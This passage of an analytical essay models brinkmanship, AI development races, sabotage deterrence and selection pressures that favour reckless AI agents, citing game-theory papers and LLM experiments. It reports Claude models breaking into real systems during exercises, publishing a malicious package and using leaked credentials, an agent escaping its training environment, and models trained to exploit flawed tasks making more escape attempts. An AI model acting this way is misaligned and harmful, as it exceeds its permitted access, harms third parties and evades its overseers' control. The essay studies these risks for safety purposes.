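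The politicians thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either explicit threat, but they were about 9 percentage points less willing to defy the automated one. Greater credibility, at least as measured here, can't explain that gap. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or thought an unprecedented threat would be easier to cite as a reason for backing down. Reading the two versions one after the other may also have made the difference between them more noticeable.

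All three experiments also removed the hardest obstacle to such a threat, which is showing the target that it is real. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real target would have to find this out for itself and rule out a hidden override, which a leader would have good reason to keep to gain automation's credibility without its danger.

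The danger is considerable even if the opponent always gives in. Suppose the system has a 0.1 percent chance each month of launching by mistake. Over a year, the chance is about 1.2 percent, which exceeds the 1 percent risk limit of a state that would lose 2,000 in a war. A leader of that state who kept the system on for a year would run more risk than the prize justified.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was an error and did not report an attack. A fully automated system would have no officer to make that judgment. Even the Soviet system known as Dead Hand left the launch to a person. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

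Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as states that have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Their list does not include Russia, the state in the experiments.

### A race in which haste is the risk

States may also compete to build advanced AI first. Such a race resembles brinkmanship if a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions and a careless winner could cause a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with both conditions.

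Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions p, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − p finishes first. Its AI then works with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. With these payoffs, the risk limit is also e if the rival would build its AI safely.

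In one example, two states know each other's capability, the gap between them is 0.4, and their enmity is 0.8. If the leader takes precautions of p, the trailing state can overtake it only by taking precautions below p − 0.4, so the trailing state's AI would work with a probability of at most about p − 0.4. If the trailing state lets the leader win, it gets 0.2 × p on average. It therefore prefers to stay behind as long as p is no more than 0.5. The leader takes precautions of 0.5 and wins, with an even chance of disaster.

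The leader's precautions equal the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 0.8, a gap of only 0.1 reduces precautions to 0.125 and raises the chance of disaster to 87.5 percent. With a gap of 0.8 or more, the leader can be completely safe. The trailing state never wins this race, but the leader's level of precaution depends on how willing the trailing state is to neglect safety.

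More rivals usually make a close second place more likely. The following chances of disaster come from the paper's formulas, for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No team's capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
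| **Every team's** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that can see it is just ahead or just behind has a specific reason to cut corners. The risk of disaster also falls as capability comes to matter more than haste. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1 have a disaster 23 percent of the time.

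Armstrong and colleagues don't let a team drop out. Adding that option to the example with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.8 turns the race into Chicken, because a team with no rival would take full precautions:

| | Leader gets | Trailing state gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| **Only the leader quits** | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Only the trailing state quits** | 1 | 0.2 |

When two states are close in capability, each would rather quit than race a determined rival, so the trailing state could win by convincing the leader that it will never quit. This stops working once the gap is large enough. At an enmity of 0.8, a leader more than 0.16 ahead does better to keep racing whatever its rival does, so capability alone decides the race.

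### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that can't win the AI race might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival that built a superintelligent AI would threaten their survival whether or not it kept control of the system. States would therefore disable threatening projects before completion. The paper calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

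*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but Iran and North Korea were much weaker than their attackers, whereas a trailing state in an AI race has to threaten a stronger one.

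A threat to attack a rival's AI project is credible only if the trailing state would accept the resulting risk of war. Suppose that state values the present balance at 0, a nuclear war at −100 and a rival's superintelligence at −60. The highest risk of nuclear war it would accept to stop the project is then 60 percent, so it would order a missile strike on a data center that carried a 30 percent risk if there were no other way to stop the project. If it values a rival's superintelligence at only −5, its limit is 5 percent. It might still use a cyberattack with a 2 percent risk of war, but its threat of a missile strike would be a bluff. The proposal therefore depends on the trailing state seeing defeat in the race as nearly as bad as war, and on the leader knowing this.

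Gradual progress makes the threat harder to believe. If the loss of 60 comes in thirty steps of 2, no single step justifies more than about a 2 percent risk. A government that looks ahead would treat the next step as the first of thirty, but its rival might doubt that it would start a war over one new model. If the project is already under way, the threat is also an attempt at compellence, which nuclear states have found difficult. The trailing state has one advantage, which is that it would be defending its present security.

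*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some appeal in MAIM because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that if projects become hard to hack or sabotage, the threat would rest on missile strikes alone and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. A leading state could cause this by using its own AI to harden its computers, even if it didn't mean to provoke anyone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a stable standoff requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's projects and to sabotage them. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this visibility can raise or lower the danger of a race. If two teams know their own capability and can also see each other's, the chance of disaster falls from 56 to 42 percent in the table's case with an enmity of 0.5. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 4, it rises from 8 to 23 percent. Under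 conditions like those in the second case, visibility would reduce the danger only if the threat of sabotage stopped the race.

### How far apart the United States and China are

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is wide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, and even the top of it is about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

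A comparison of single sites could mislead if China spread its chips more widely. But Somala and Bye (2026) reach a similar conclusion about production in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, finding that Huawei makes roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia also sells outside the United States, so this ratio does not exactly compare the two countries. Smuggling would not close the gap. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

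The gap between the two countries' models looks much smaller when measured in time. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, by the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), puts the American lead at nine months, up from a previous three to six months. This is a rough figure from a newsletter. Parekh says that Chinese companies stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others abroad and training on the outputs of American models, and that Washington and American AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026.

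In the race model, a lead gives the leader time to take precautions. If complete precautions would take 18 months, a nine-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and at an enmity of 0.8 the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent. With a three-month lead, it would be 79 percent. By this reasoning, export controls that widen the lead make the race safer only if they don't make the rivals much more hostile. If the lead grew from six months to nine while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise slightly, from 33 to 37.5 percent.

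### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Outsiders can count missiles better than they can observe progress in AI. Cottier and Bye inferred the power of the Horinger site from the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, then estimated which chips were inside. The top of their range is four times the bottom. Even with an exact figure, outsiders would know little about the methods in use or the models a company keeps private.

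The first nuclear test was unmistakable, but no one knows where the threshold for superintelligence lies. A state that wants to stop a rival short of it has to decide which model is the last tolerable one. If it acts too early, its threat seems out of proportion, and if it waits too long, the rival may already have the means to defeat any sabotage.

Private firms build the most advanced American systems, and they race each other as well as China. In the model, the leader's precautions depend on the gap between the first and second teams, whatever their nationality. If two American firms were a month apart and complete precautions took 18 months, the gap would be only 0.06, and the leader would take few precautions even if China were far behind. Firms may be less hostile to each other than states are, in which case the leader would take more precautions. At an enmity of 0.2, its precautions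 would be 0.28 instead of 0.07.

A firm may also accept more risk than its country should. Suppose a firm would gain 10 by winning, lose 10 by giving way and lose everything it has, worth 40, in a disaster. Its risk limit is 40 percent. If the public had the same stakes but would lose 2,000 in the disaster, its limit would be 1 percent.

Finally, an AI system might become dangerous before anyone notices, whereas a nuclear explosion is impossible to miss. Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In Powell's game, both sides always know the risk and can quit when it gets too high, but AI developers have only estimates. Suppose three firms would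 each accept a 10 percent risk, the true risk is 15 percent, and they estimate it at 8, 15 and 22 percent. The firm with the lowest estimate goes ahead and unknowingly exceeds its own limit, even though it has no more resolve than the others.

### Proposals for shared limits

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that by September 2026 OpenAI, one of the leading firms, was publicly asking for someone to slow the race. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that competitors might be hard to persuade.

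On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would measure capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

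Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A firm could say this without giving anything up. A pause in September is a stronger signal of resolve. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment. But outsiders can't easily check how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and the company may have needed time for repairs anyway. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which is a reason to expect them to resist limits.

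The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a separate proposal on the same day. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check how they manage those risks. AI must also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

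The race model shows why independent checks matter. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.8, an agreement to take full precautions would give the leader and the trailing state payoffs of 1 and 0.2, compared with 0.125 and 0.025 if both race. Both would gain from the agreement, but the trailing state could gain more by cheating. If it reduced its precautions to just under 0.9, it would win the race and raise its average payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.9. The leader has no such incentive to cheat, so its support for a shared limit is weak evidence that the limit would hold.

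OpenAI's proposal doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The British plan includes independent checks, but the announcement sets no capability limit and no penalty. Without enforcement, the trailing state in the example would comply only if its enmity fell to 0.1 or less, meaning that it expected to get at least nine tenths as much from the leader's success as from its own.

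## Whether selection favors reckless agents

Agents can become more willing to take risks without anyone deciding that they should. If people keep the agents that get good results and drop the rest, those that remain may be the ones that took the most risk. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents that accept more risk win more contests.
2. People train, buy or copy the agents that win.
3. The people who choose don't bear the full cost when a contest ends in disaster.

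Biologists have a simple model of how far such a process can go.

### How many hawks a population can hold

Suppose a large population of equally strong agents contains *hawks*, which always insist, and *doves*, which always yield, and that they meet in random pairs. As before, the prize is V and a fight costs the loser C. Let p be the share of hawks. A hawk meets another hawk with probability p and otherwise takes the prize from a dove, while a dove gets something only from another dove. Their average payoffs are:

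Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

The hawk's advantage over the dove is (V − pC)/2, which is positive when p is below V/C and negative when p is above it. If people copy whichever type earns more, the population settles at a share of V/C hawks. With V = 4 and C = 10, that share is 40 percent, and two hawks fight in 16 percent of meetings. The first premise is therefore only partly true, because hawks do well when they are scarce but badly when they mostly meet each other.

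This limit weakens if someone else pays for the fights. If a fraction e of the cost falls on others, each hawk acts as if a defeat cost only (1 − e)C, and the share of hawks becomes V/((1 − e)C):

| Fraction of the cost that falls on others | Hawks | Meetings that end in a fight | Average total value of a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 40% | 16% | 2.4 |
| **0.25** | 53% | 28% | 1.2 |
| **0.5** | 80% | 64% | −2.4 |
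| **0.6 or more** | 100% | 100% | −6 |

The last column is the prize minus all the costs of fighting, including those that fall on others. When others bear half the cost, the contests destroy more value than the prizes are worth. When their share is 0.6 or more, a hawk loses no more from a defeat than the prize is worth, so doves never do better than hawks and eventually die out.

Whether the hawks are reckless depends on who bears the loss from a fight. If part of the loss falls on outsiders, such as other users of a cluster that two agents crash, the hawks are bold but not reckless, because they serve their own principals as well as doves would. If the principals bear the whole loss, but the developer deciding which agents to keep counts only half of it, the population again reaches 80 percent hawks. The hawks are then reckless, because a hawk averages −1.6 for its principal and a dove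 averages 0.4.

### What rankings and short tests miss

People who choose agents often see which agents won but not what winning cost. In the population with 40 percent hawks, both types earn 1.2 per meeting, but hawks win 80 percent of their contests and doves win 30 percent, counting an even split as half a win. A leaderboard of wins would rank every hawk above every dove, although neither type is better for its principal. If 80 percent of agents were hawks and principals bore the whole loss, hawks would still win 60 percent of their contests and doves 10 percent, even though the hawks would be losing their principals money.

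Comparing two agents by playing them against each other has a similar flaw. A hawk never earns less, on average, than its opponent, since it beats a dove and ties with another hawk. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, show that selection tends to favor strategies of this kind in small populations, even if they lower everyone's payoffs. With a prize of 3 and a fighting cost of 10, a single hawk had a better-than-random chance of taking over a population of up to 13, and a worse-than-random chance in larger populations. In a small group, each opponent is a large share of the competition, so harming one brings a larger relative advantage. A developer that tests two candidate agents only against each other is using a population of two, the smallest possible.

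Short tests can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent wins a prize of 10 in each contest by running a 1 percent risk of losing 2,000. It averages about −10 per contest, while a cautious agent earns 5. In a test of 50 contests, the risky agent has a 60 percent chance (0.99 to the 50th power) of avoiding disaster, in which case it appears twice as good as the cautious one. A tester would need about 300 contests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one disaster.

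### When one side is stronger

Real contestants are rarely equal, and a strong enough side should insist whatever its opponent does. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker argued in 1976 that animals should therefore assess each other's strength and the weaker one should leave early. Red deer, for example, roar and walk side by side before they fight, according to *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*. If assessment works, fights should be longest between near equals.

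Young male swimming crabs fit this prediction. In *Size-Dependent Agonistic Interaction Patterns in Juvenile Male Swimming Crabs (Portunus trituberculatus)*, large crabs fought longer and harder against rivals close to their own size, and small crabs avoided large ones. Female stalk-eyed flies fit it only in part. *Condition, not eyespan, predicts contest outcome in female stalk-eyed flies, Teleopsis dalmanni* reports that larger flies tended to win, but that lopsided fights were no shorter than even ones, so the flies may not assess their rivals.

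The animal evidence gives the first premise limited support, because fighting ability often predicts the winner better than aggressiveness does. *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species* examined pairs of species in which one won at least 80 percent of encounters, and the larger species was the usual winner in 87 percent of those pairs. In *Male Weaponry in a Fighting Cricket*, the male with the larger head and jaws won 27 of 39 fights between males of similar weight.

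Studies of pigs come closest to separating the two traits. *Social behavior in farm animals* reports that a pig's aggressiveness did not predict whether it won, although aggressive pigs won more of the contests that never escalated. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* found that a pig's previous wins and losses mattered more than its aggressiveness early in a contest. Aggressiveness seems to help mainly when no opponent tests it, which is a concern for AI agents because many of their disputes probably end when one side withdraws a request.

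In 1987 the biologist Alan Grafen pointed out that an animal that would lose every assessment, and so never hold a territory or breed, gains nothing by continuing to give way. He called this the *desperado effect*. Suppose a small company's agent would win only a fifth of its fights. With V = 4 and C = 10, it averages −7.2 in a fight and should normally yield. But if the company will fail without the prize, and it would also lose 10 by failing, yielding is worth −10 and fighting is still worth −7.2. The agent is then bold rather than reckless, because it expects to lose less by fighting, and a stronger opponent would be wrong to expect it to yield.

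### Selection for overconfidence

Agents may also take risks because they misjudge their own strength. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models contestants that claim a prize only if they believe they are stronger than their opponent. If both claim it, both lose some fitness and the stronger one wins. Each contestant sees its opponent's strength with some random error and may consistently overrate or underrate its own.

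Selection led to overconfidence when the ratio of the prize's value to the harm from a conflict was above about 0.7, and to underconfidence when it was below. Accurate self-assessment was stable only at the threshold itself, and the bias in either direction grew as opponents became harder to judge. Overconfident contestants gained by claiming prizes that stronger but more cautious rivals left alone. If a conflict harmed the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, the threshold for overconfidence fell to about 0.45.

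Hawk–Dove is the extreme case of this model, where hawks have unlimited confidence and doves have none. Moderately overconfident contestants beat both, so selection in the model does not produce agents that insist regardless of the odds.

The model also does not show that selection produces recklessness. The contestants' rule for claiming a prize ignores how much the prize is worth and how much harm a conflict would do them. Overconfidence corrects for this when prizes are valuable, and the resulting behavior benefits them. The behavior becomes reckless if the harm from conflict rises and the bias remains. Developers could cause this by training agents in contests where the prize's value equals the harm from a conflict, and then deploying them where a conflict does ten times as much harm.

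### How selection acts on AI agents

Training rewards make an agent more likely to repeat whatever preceded success. In a simulation nobody suffers from a disaster, so the agent learns to avoid one only if the developer includes a penalty for it. Training for competitive success can also produce behavior the developer did not intend. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. These results concern deception, so they are only indirect evidence about recklessness.

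Leaderboards affect which agents developers promote and customers notice. Customers select agents directly by keeping the ones that get them better terms. They bear their own losses, so they have a reason to avoid reckless agents, but they may see only a short run of results. Users can also copy each other's prompts and settings. In bargaining experiments, prompts that made agents more patient than their principals helped many sellers. Such prompts could spread through copying to contests where waiting is dangerous.

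In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents answer arithmetic problems for pay. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only their prompts differed. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a profitable agent's prompt took its place. Apart from random variation, this copying was the only cause of change in the market. The agents received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them.

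In one version of the market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In the other, they paid for every token (a short piece of text) they produced, and wrong answers cost nothing. Token use fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Agents that wrote less reasoned less, so selection for brevity also selected for wrong answers. Without selection, accuracy drifted upward, so drift can't explain the drop.

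Such a market could select for recklessness in the same way if it rewards only closed deals and agents that accept more risk close more of them. In eight of the ten runs in which tokens cost money, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder, so one habit can take over a whole population quickly.

People disagree about how much danger such processes pose. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argued in 2026 that evolving AI is still domesticated, not feral, because people choose what to breed. This is a fair objection to the idea that selection will escape human control, but the people who set the prices in Pilgrim and colleagues' market had full control and still got a trait they had not priced.

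### What happens when language models compete

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models under selection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each population had 24 agents, starting with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each phase, the better-scoring types multiplied and the worst could die out.

When a match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, leaving little time to retaliate, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2 percent of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent and died out. The other 8 survivors all used a strategy that also opens by defecting. When the chance of ending was 10 percent, OpenAI's model grew from 2 agents to 3 and Gemini stayed at 2. At 25 percent, the population didn't change. Each tournament ran only once, but the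 pattern fits the standard theory that cooperation benefits parties that expect to meet again.

The simulated nuclear crises described earlier involved later Gemini and OpenAI models, and Payne found that these models behaved similarly to the ones in these tournaments. Gemini won the fewest crises, so a disposition similar to the one that took over a tournament population did worst in the crises.

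More recent models give less reason to expect aggressive agents to take over. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four of these models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the same game. In each of thousands of simulated populations of 12 agents, higher-scoring agents replaced others until only one attitude was left. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers and agents made no errors in play, the aggressive attitude took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

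The least favorable result was 77 percent, but eight of the twelve agents in that case were aggressive at the start, so chance alone would have given 67 percent. The aggressive attitude beat chance in only six of the 48 combinations of model, prompt and starting condition, and in all six, each move had a 10 percent chance of being flipped by mistake. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, which gave opponents plenty of time to retaliate. The results may be quite different for agents that meet only once.

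In Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, selection worked through copying by users. Each of 512 simulated users picked one of three models and told it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. Users then tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. The agents played in groups of 4 or 64, without knowing who had done what. In the table, a result of 0 is the worst total the group could get and 100 the best:

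| Game | Groups of 4: group-minded users | Groups of 4: result | Groups of 64: group-minded users | Groups of 64: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paying for a shared good** | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| **Preventing a shared disaster** | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| **Using a shared resource** | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

The third premise helps explain why large groups did so much worse. In the first game, a player that withholds its contribution deprives the group of 2 units, which the members would have shared equally. The other members bear 75 percent of that loss in a group of four and 98 percent in a group of 64. The selfish agents were not trying to make an opponent back down, so the experiment is better evidence about losses shifted onto others than about resolve. It also leaves out reasons real users have for not switching, such as loyalty and the effort involved.

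These results depend a good deal on the game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, cooperative programs did well under selection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but programs that maximized their own payoff took over in a more complicated grid game.

The behavior of existing models is also a poor guide to what selection would produce. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five models, taken together, became more cooperative as payoffs grew. In a simulation of selection, however, larger payoffs helped agents that always defect, because payoff differences then more strongly influenced which agents others copied. The caution models show when stakes are high might therefore not survive if people copied whichever agents won the most.

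### Reckless conduct in cybersecurity tests

Some deployed models have already shown reckless dispositions. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

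In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

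Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The model accepted a large risk for a small gain, and any loss would have fallen on others. This was not resolve in a contest, because no opponent was competing with the model for a prize. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such behavior.

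The incidents don't show that selection caused the behavior. Anthropic found no single root cause. It found that Mythos 5 sometimes argued its way around rules during training, but did so less often as training went on. We would expect the opposite if the rewards had encouraged it. Newer models have also generally been more careful.

Other findings do suggest that selection can contribute. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its training tasks. In a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, this version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. Anthropic suspects that learning to exploit flawed tasks also explains much of the difference between its models in attempts to escape a restricted environment.

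Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced accepting failure on impossible tasks. The version without this practice did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic expected customers to prefer it too and released it. The company now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct. Here people chose the agent they preferred to work with and unknowingly got a less careful one. But this was a single choice and may not be typical.

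### What holds reckless agents back

Hawks limit their own numbers by fighting each other, and this limit is stronger where agents often meet their own type. Suppose a fifth of each agent's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. With V = 4 and C = 10, the share of hawks falls from 40 to 15 percent, because even a rare hawk now gets into many fights. This may partly explain why group-minded users did better in Willis and colleagues' small groups, some of which would have contained only users like themselves. The same limit would apply to copies of a popular model that often compete with each other.

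Liability shifts some of the cost of fighting back to the fighters. If half the cost falls on outsiders, and courts make the fighters pay 60 percent of that half, outsiders bear 20 percent of the total instead of 50. The share of hawks then falls from 80 to 50 percent, and the share of meetings that lead to fights falls from 64 to 25 percent. But courts can't collect more than a firm has. A firm worth 5 that could cause 1,000 in damage will act as if it could lose only 5, and with a prize of 4 the share of hawks is again 80 percent.

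Repeated dealings help discourage recklessness when opponents can retaliate, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer matches. In Chicken, however, an opponent that remembers an agent's past aggression may yield sooner, so repetition doesn't always have this effect.

Customers and trading partners can also refuse to deal with hawks, as other agents did with "The Art of the Deal". Suppose doves recognize a hawk and leave in a fraction s of their meetings with it, so that neither side gets anything. A hawk then averages (1 − s)V against doves, while a dove averages V/2 against other doves. If doves leave a quarter of the time, the share of hawks falls from 40 to 25 percent. If they leave at least half the time, hawks can't spread in a population of doves, even when most of the cost of fighting falls on others. Refusing works only in bargaining, since an opponent that walks away from a game of Chicken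 leaves the hawk with the prize.

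## How designers can keep agents from becoming reckless

A well-designed agent holds firm until the risk exceeds what its principal's payoffs justify, then gives way. Making an agent always give way is the easiest way to prevent recklessness, but opponents who learn of this will insist every time, and its principal will get nothing. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game, and in most of them it held back.

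### Matching the risk limit to the principal's payoffs

The most direct remedy is to give the agent its principal's values for winning, giving way and disaster, and have it calculate its risk limit from them. In the contest for the computing slot, each side would lose 100 in an outage. The laboratory's limit is 40/140, or about 29 percent, and the retailer's is 10/110, or about 9 percent. An agent that keeps to a 29 percent limit is hard to intimidate, since a sensible retailer will give way long before the risk gets that high.

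A separate program could track the risk and withdraw the claim at the limit, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the model's tendency to take risks. This safeguard depends on an accurate estimate of risk. If the true risk is twice the estimate, the laboratory's agent could run a 57 percent risk while the estimate is still within its limit. As in Powell's game, the limit is only a maximum, and the agent can withdraw before reaching it.

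Developers can also train caution into the model. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a moderately risk-averse character and trained four open-weight models to behave as if they had been given the description. The intended agent takes a sure $40 over a 50 percent chance of $100, but prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5. After training, Google's two Gemma models behaved as intended almost as well as they did when given the written description, while Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less.

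The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely". The best Qwen models trained on the description made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for Qwen models trained on worked examples. For Gemma, training on worked examples worked at least as well as training on the description.

Dhoot and colleagues wanted to make misaligned agents prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion, so their models chose between gambles and never faced an opponent. As side effects, the training made the larger Gemma model too cautious in close cases and strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. That preference might make an agent concede too early in slow bargaining.

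The right degree of caution depends on the stakes. The intended agent values x dollars at −e^(−0.01x), so it is almost neutral about gambles over a dollar but would refuse nearly any risk of losing $100,000. For the laboratory, whose payoffs are in thousands of dollars, the curve would have to be about a thousand times flatter. Even then, the agent would accept at most a 16 percent risk instead of 29 percent, and an opponent willing to accept 20 percent could take a slot that the laboratory had good reason to contest.

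A model's caution also varies with who bears the loss. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Kimi, a Chinese model, were less cautious on behalf of AI systems when only tokens were at stake. They became more cautious when the outcome would affect those systems' computing resources or alter their behavior. Other models, including GPT-5.6, reacted the same way to both consequences. A developer should therefore measure an agent's risk limit with the kind of loss its principal faces.

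### Making principals pay for the damage

An agent with an accurate risk limit can still endanger others if its principal doesn't pay for their losses. Suppose an outage would also cost the cluster's other users 800. If the laboratory and the retailer each had to pay half of that, the laboratory's limit would fall from 29 percent to about 7 percent, and the retailer's from 9 percent to about 2 percent. The laboratory could still outlast the retailer, but the contest would end at a risk of no more than 2 percent.

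Liability works this well only if it applies to both sides. If the courts could not hold the retailer liable and only the laboratory had to pay its half, the laboratory's limit would be 7 percent and the retailer's would still be 9. The retailer would then get the slot because it could ignore the harm to others.

Since courts can't collect more than a firm has, the cluster's operator could require a deposit or insurance before letting an agent in. An insurer covering a loss of 400 would need to charge 4 for every percentage point of risk, so a principal with a riskier agent would pay more even in years without an outage. The insurer would need records of the agent's behavior, and the operator would need logs to tell which agent had caused an outage, though the logs might only show that both had insisted. Neither deposits nor insurance can cover a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

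### Scoring agents on what they risk

Developers can penalize an agent for the risk it runs instead of waiting for a disaster to lower its score. The earlier agent won 10 by running a 1 percent risk of losing 2,000. A developer who knows the risk can subtract 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 from that agent's score in every contest, which puts it below the cautious agent's steady 5 from the start.

In a simulation, the developer could also make disasters twenty times as frequent and count each as a loss of 100. The average loss from disasters stays the same, but a test of 50 contests is almost certain to include a disaster. This method fails if the agent notices the higher risk and becomes more careful than it would be in use.

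Another approach gives extra weight to the worst results. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The method trains one model to follow a risk level that the user can change, and the experiments include levels not used in training.

Such a measure can easily be too strict. Suppose an agent wins 10 per contest by running a 0.1 percent risk of losing 2,000. It averages about 8, compared with 5 for the cautious agent, but the worst 5 percent of its results average −30. A developer who ranked agents by their worst 5 percent would discard the agent that was better for its principal, and might be left with agents that any determined opponent could beat.

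### Conceding without inviting threats

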